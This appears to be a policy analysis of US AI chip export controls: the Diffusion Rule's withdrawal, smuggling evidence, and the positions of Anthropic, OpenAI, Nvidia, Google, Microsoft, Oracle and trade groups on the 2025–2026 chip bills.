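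Lowering the limit to 500 chips would raise the number of front companies needed from 30 to 100. Shell companies are cheap to set up, so a lower limit would help mainly by giving investigators more chances to catch one. That makes Anthropic's request for enforcement money more important than its request for a lower threshold. The exception was also a poor way to get the millions of chips in Amodei's forecast, since a million H100s would take nearly 600 companies and about $24 billion.

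A lower threshold would also burden honest buyers, such as universities and small firms. In recommendations dated the same day as Anthropic's comment, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wanted small quantities of chips to remain easy to export. It proposed cap-like restrictions on countries that might overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

### Nvidia's reply and the evidence on smuggling

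Anthropic said in its summary that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these claims as "tall tales", according to Nolan (2025) in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*. Its spokesperson ridiculed the idea that anyone could move "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" this way, and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was more important than any one company's interest, and that smuggling and the use of shell companies were well documented.

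Anthropic had taken both stories from news reports, but Nvidia had good reason to object to its evidence. The report Anthropic cited for the baby bump was about a woman carrying some 200 Intel desktop processors, which are not AI chips. Another case involved 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million, that a South Korean company sent to China between 2020 and 2023. They cost about $230 each, roughly a hundredth as much as an H100, so they were not top AI chips either.

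Anthropic had better evidence, which Nvidia did not address. Prosecutors in Singapore were pursuing a $390 million fraud case over servers that Anthropic said contained Nvidia chips and went to DeepSeek. The Information had also reported that several smuggling networks regularly handled deals worth more than $100 million. The more recent $2.5 billion server prosecution and Huang's acknowledgement of smuggling are further evidence. These cases establish that smugglers operate on a large scale, but not how many chips reach China in total.

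Nvidia had more to lose from the rule than any AI lab. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that American chipmakers were already being pushed out of China. He said the Diffusion Rule, without significant changes, would force them to retreat from the rest of the world too.

### What the other companies wanted

Fortune (2025) reported in March that the big AI companies all wanted the administration to revise the rule, but in different ways. Most supported controls on China and objected to limits on other countries.

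In its submission of 13 March, OpenAI (2025) proposed keeping the three tiers but moving many more countries into Tier 1. Countries would qualify by committing to democratic principles for AI and posing a low risk of diverting chips. Tier 2 would shrink to countries with a record of letting chips leak to China, and BIS would remove the country caps. OpenAI wanted to keep existing chip controls on China and suggested extending them to chips for large-scale inference (running trained models) and reinforcement learning. That description fits the H20, which Anthropic had asked the government to control a week earlier. OpenAI also suggested building technical protections into chips for Tier 2 countries. Such protections can include location verification.

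OpenAI's reasoning was commercial as well as strategic. The company described the world outside China and China's few allies as a market, and wanted as much of that market as possible to build on American AI. That policy would benefit a company that sells AI services worldwide, just as caps on chip exports would benefit a company short of chips.

Google's *Response to the … Request for Information* (2025), also dated 13 March, was less specific. It supported the rule's security goals but said the rule might impose "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Google asked for simpler licensing and, like Anthropic, more resources for BIS.

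In February, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race* had proposed keeping the rule's security standards for data centres and removing its numerical caps. Microsoft objected to placing friendly countries in Tier 2, such as Poland, where it had just announced a $700 million expansion. It said customers there now doubted they could buy enough computing capacity in future. Microsoft planned to spend more than half of its $80 billion AI infrastructure budget that year in the United States, so the limits on Tier 2 countries probably worried it more than the requirement to keep half its computing power there.

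Oracle's opposition was the strongest. In early January, Oracle executive Glueck (2025) attacked a draft of the rule in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* as one of the most destructive regulations ever to hit the American technology industry. A month later, in *America Last*, Glueck (2025) called on the government to withdraw the rule and consult the industry on a new one. Glueck still supported strict controls on China and wrote that American industry "does not oppose greater export controls in this space".

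One of Glueck's better arguments was that the percentage limits did not reflect risk. If a company installed more chips in the United States for video games, it could send more chips abroad, even though the risk abroad had not changed. He also calculated that the limits of 25 and 7 per cent reduced 143 Tier 2 countries to about three and a half. This is misleading because dividing 25 by 7 gives only the number of countries that could receive the maximum share. A company could also have put 1 per cent of its chips in each of 25 countries.

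| Company | Controls on China | Limits on Tier 2 countries | What to do with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighten | Keep, with a lower no-licence threshold and more chips for trusted countries | Keep and strengthen |
| OpenAI | Keep, possibly extend | Remove country caps and move many countries to Tier 1 | Revise |
| Google | Supported the security goals | Concerned about the burden on American cloud companies | Rebalance |
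| Microsoft | Keep | Remove caps, keep security standards | Simplify |
| Oracle | Keep, open to more | Opposed | Withdraw and start again |
| Nvidia | Complained of losing the market | Opposed | Change significantly |

Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia all argued that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to China. Anthropic thought these countries would have no other supplier, and would have to invest in American infrastructure and accept American rules. Huawei's output is so small beside Nvidia's that China probably could not have replaced much American supply in the short run. The longer-term risk is harder to dismiss. Glueck argued that unmet demand would finance Chinese chipmakers, and *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned of a gradual loss of American control as Tier 2 countries built alternatives.

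### The withdrawal and Anthropic's response to the AI Action Plan

Shortly before the 15 May deadline, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It promised a replacement but went months without settling on one, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*. BIS's older rules stayed in force, requiring licences for China and a list of other countries, and for companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent company. Anthropic had asked for a threshold below 1,700 chips, but under these rules a Polish or Singaporean company could buy any number of chips for its own data centre without a licence.

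The administration set out its own approach in the AI Action Plan in July. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a plan to align allies' controls with America's and stop their companies from filling orders that American firms had to refuse. If allies did not cooperate, the United States could threaten tariffs or apply its own export rules to foreign products made with American technology. This approach relied on pressuring supplier countries, whereas the Diffusion Rule had limited how many chips buyers could get.

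Anthropic welcomed much of the plan, including its statement that the United States should deny adversaries advanced computing power. It objected to the administration's decision earlier that month to allow H20 sales to China again. Anthropic conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw processing power than the H20. But it said no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory speed, which limits how much computing a model can use while answering a question. It also said Huawei could not make enough chips, and it rejected the idea that buying American chips would distract Beijing from trying to become self-sufficient.

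The response did not mention the Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic had called essential less than three months earlier. In the response, Anthropic asked the administration to maintain controls on the H20 but did not ask Congress to require them.

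## Where Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs stand on the chip bills

Anthropic supports all three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. It is the only frontier lab known to support all three. OpenAI went quiet on chip controls during 2026, then in November backed the effort in Congress, though it is unclear whether it has endorsed any bill by name. Google appears to have taken no public position, but it belongs to a trade association that opposes all three bills. Microsoft and Amazon supported an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have helped them get chips.

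### How Anthropic came to support legislation

In 2025 Anthropic mostly asked the executive branch to use its existing powers better. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified to the House Select Committee on China on 25 June. Representative Ritchie Torres said he had heard that chips still available to China had very fast memory, and asked whether the government had designed its 2022 controls properly. Clark answered that the Commerce Department needed more technical staff to design the rules and monitor compliance. Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls*. He also recommended the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with Chinese companies' use of American chips through cloud services.

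In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all backed the GAIN AI Act, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. The bill would only have given American buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries under arms embargoes. Once American buyers had their chips, the Commerce Department could still have licensed sales to China, including sales of the H20, which Anthropic had spent much of the year asking the department to stop.

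Anthropic next testified on 2 December 2025 and did not name a bill. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important factor America could control in its AI competition with China. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, praised the administration for keeping Blackwell chips from China and urged it to refuse H200-class chips too, whichever company made them. He compared relaxing the controls to the Clinton administration's decision to admit China to the World Trade Organization. Trump approved H200 sales later that month.

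Some of Chhabra's evidence overstated the American lead. He said the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American-designed chips were probably being made in about a hundred times the quantity. Together those figures imply roughly 400 times the computing power. Somala and Bye later estimated Nvidia's output of computing power at only about 25 times Huawei's. The comparisons cover different companies and dates, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

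Chhabra also wanted allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment and to cut Chinese factories off from their tools, parts and servicing. The MATCH Act has much the same aims. On remote access, he asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese-owned companies' use of American frontier models. Anthropic had already barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude, wherever they were based, and Chhabra said this had put national security ahead of near-term profit. A general rule would have made Anthropic's American competitors give up the same business.

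In January 2026 Amodei told Axios that he was asking lawmakers to cut off exports of advanced chips and other high-tech components to China. On 10 February he met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat. Warren told reporters afterwards that she and Jim Banks would introduce a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. She said she and Amodei had discussed keeping advanced chips in the United States. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* does not quote Amodei endorsing the bill, and the timing of Warren's announcement is not evidence that he asked for it.

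The clearest endorsement came in September. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reported on the 8th that Anthropic supported all three bills and was leaving the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. ITI had written to Congress the week before to ask it to drop the bills from the defence package. ITI confirmed that Anthropic had left because of its position on them.

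Anthropic moved towards supporting statutes unevenly. It backed one in November 2025, argued mainly for executive action in December, and proposed no chip statute in its long policy paper of May 2026. The bills it now supports fall short of what Chhabra requested. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Commerce keep licensing the H200 for China after notifying Congress, whereas Chhabra wanted no such sales.

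### ITI's objections and the supporters' reply

ITI argued in its letter of 3 September to the Armed Services Committees of both chambers that the bills would hurt American dominance in global markets. In its statement on Anthropic's departure, ITI added that the bills would "undermine the American tech stack", meaning the chips, models, software and data-centre services that American companies sell abroad.

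In March, shortly before a House committee voted on the Chip Security Act, ITI had explained how this might happen. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, it accepted that companies can have good commercial reasons to check where their chips are, but it objected to the government requiring them to. ITI expected foreign customers to see a tracking mandate as a sign of growing American control over the technology, to worry about security and privacy, and to look for other suppliers.

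This is a reasonable concern about the Chip Security Act, which would cover exports to friendly countries as well as risky ones. A bank in Frankfurt might well dislike buying a processor that reports its location to an American company. But the current House text would accept checks that need no tracking device, such as on-site audits. The concern applies less to the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose ban covers China and other adversaries. Other customers would also struggle to find a substitute soon, because Huawei makes so few chips.

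Liz O'Bagy, who directs federal policy at TechNet, another technology trade association, warns that new controls could speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency and so become less effective over time. She also expects location tracking to raise costs for American companies and consumers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD, calls the proposed security features costly and unproven. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that can meet some of the Chip Security Act's requirements, which weakens the claim that they are impractical.

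ITI called the AI OVERWATCH Act's 18-month ban "an eternity", according to Curi. That is a long time for a company like Nvidia, which aims to release new AI chips every year, but much less so on Amodei's timetable. If the president signed the bill in December 2026 and the ban began at once, it would end in June 2028. It would outlast 2027, the year by which Amodei expects very powerful AI, but would cover less than half of the time left in the critical period he described to ChinaTalk, which runs to 2030.

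The bills' supporters reply that the existing controls are too easy to undo, as the government's 2025 reversal on the H20 showed. American Compass, a conservative think tank, says the AI OVERWATCH Act would codify existing restrictions on the most advanced chips. American Compass is also among the supporters of a letter asking Congress to keep all three bills in the final defence package. The letter, reproduced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, quotes the administration's own AI Action Plan in support.

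A statute's durability is an advantage only if the control is a good one, because it would also make a badly chosen threshold harder to correct. ITI and O'Bagy think the controls themselves are mistaken. The supporters' best answer is that the AI OVERWATCH Act is modest in scope. Its strictest provision mostly preserves a policy on Blackwell that the administration says it already wants.

In June 2026, Commerce placed export controls on Anthropic's latest AI models, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Commerce has since lifted the controls, but the episode showed that it had the discretion to quickly use export powers against a company that had argued for their use.

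### OpenAI's changes of position

OpenAI's public requests became vaguer between 2025 and mid-2026. In March 2025 it told the administration that it supported keeping China under "strict export controls". In a letter that October it sought looser export rules for work on testing AI safety, a narrow request that doesn't necessarily conflict with strict limits on chips. In the federal AI framework it proposed in June 2026, OpenAI asked the government in a single line to "strengthen export controls". Taken literally, that goes further than keeping them, but OpenAI didn't name China or any particular control.

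On 20 October 2026 Politico reported that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits on chip sales to China. Politico's sources were congressional aides and lobbyists who knew the company's position. Supporters of the bills had been counting on OpenAI's help after the midterm elections, according to *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026). One aide described OpenAI's position as "a bit more fuzzy" than before. A lobbyist said the company was silent because nobody wanted to challenge the president.

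The sources were anonymous, and at least one was disappointed to have lost an ally, but their account fits the vaguer wording of OpenAI's June framework. The lobbyist's explanation is harder to assess because the administration's attitude to the bills was unclear. Curi reported in September that the White House had given technical help with the package, which administrations don't usually do for a measure they are determined to stop.

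OpenAI's position changed again within a month. On 13 November, *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* ("OpenAI supports congressional initiative against chip exports to China") (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was backing an initiative in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips. This establishes that OpenAI supported the general aim, but not that it endorsed the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security or MATCH Act, each of which would do something different.

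By then, the alleged Chinese intelligence operation aimed at Huang had shifted the politics of chip controls. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a possible veto-proof majority. OpenAI spoke up when supporting controls had become much less politically risky, though it may also have had other reasons.

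### Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Officials from Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they favoured the bill. Google and Meta had not commented on it, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Nvidia opposed it as unnecessary interference in the market.

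None of these cloud companies appears to have taken its own public position on the three 2026 bills. The same is true of Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Google has a position only indirectly, through its membership of ITI. This is weak evidence of Google's view, because ITI (2025) describes its letters as the collective opinion of its members and "not the position of any one company". ITI nonetheless said in September that its membership was "aligned" against the bills. Anthropic had just left ITI over the bills, and by November OpenAI was supporting the wider effort in Congress.

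Six companies, none of them a frontier AI lab, wrote to congressional leaders on 18 June 2026 in favour of the Chip Security Act. According to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, they specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology. The signatories included GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which would probably gain business from a verification requirement. The six companies argued that better checks would give officials the confidence to approve larger chip sales, the opposite of ITI's prediction about foreign demand.

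| Company | Measure | Position | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GAIN AI Act | Supported | November 2025 | Ammon News |
| Anthropic | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Supports all three | September 2026 | Curi |
| OpenAI | Effort in Congress to limit China's access to chips | Supports the aim; no endorsement of a named bill established | November 2026 | Seyfferth |
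| Google | GAIN AI Act | Had not commented | November 2025 | The Decoder |
| Google | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | No known position of its own; ITI, of which it is a member, opposes them | September 2026 | Curi |
| Microsoft | GAIN AI Act | Supported publicly | November 2025 | Ammon News |
| Amazon | GAIN AI Act | Cloud unit supported privately | November 2025 | Ammon News |
| Meta | GAIN AI Act | Had not commented | November 2025 | The Decoder |

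### What the companies stand to gain or lose

Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it benefits if they have fewer chips. It also needs many chips itself, and the GAIN AI Act would have put it ahead of Chinese buyers. These interests fit its position well, but it has some on the other side too. Nvidia said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, two weeks before Chhabra asked the government to block H200 sales. Amazon and Google are also large investors in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Both design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, so Anthropic depends less on Nvidia than many of its competitors do and risks less by antagonizing it.

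OpenAI's ties to Nvidia are larger. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in the company in February 2026. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease, where Nvidia will be the only chip supplier. These ties give OpenAI an obvious reason not to campaign against Nvidia's sales. But both were in place when OpenAI was reportedly silent in October and when it backed the effort in Congress in November, so while they may explain why it hesitated, they don't explain why it changed its mind.

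People most often explain Anthropic's position by its competition with Chinese labs and its need for scarce chips. OpenAI shares both interests, yet the two companies' positions differed for at least part of 2026, so these interests alone do not determine a company's position.

The GAIN AI Act would have given Microsoft and Amazon priority over Chinese buyers, and a clause for "trusted entities" would have let approved companies export chips without a licence. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) notes that this would have made their global operations easier. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* calls their support a rare public split between Nvidia and two of its largest customers. Mast's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would give American cloud companies a similar exemption for their own data centres abroad, so they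 have some reason to like it too. The Chip Security Act offers them less, because it would add checks on chips they install in other countries.

A company's interests can explain why it spoke and which points it left out, but they don't make its arguments wrong. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* criticised a bill that two Brookings donors, Microsoft and Amazon, supported. It argued that requiring chipmakers to certify that they had met the bill's conditions before selling to about two dozen countries would undermine the global market for American chips. Whether that is correct depends on how foreign buyers would respond, regardless of who paid for the research.

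The interests behind a claim matter more when outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic knows more than the public about how much its research depends on computing power, and Nvidia knows more about what its foreign customers would tolerate. Each has a reason to describe what it knows in a way that suits it. ITI's prediction will be easier to test if the Chip Security Act passes, because sales figures would show whether customers in countries such as Germany and Malaysia were buying fewer American chips.
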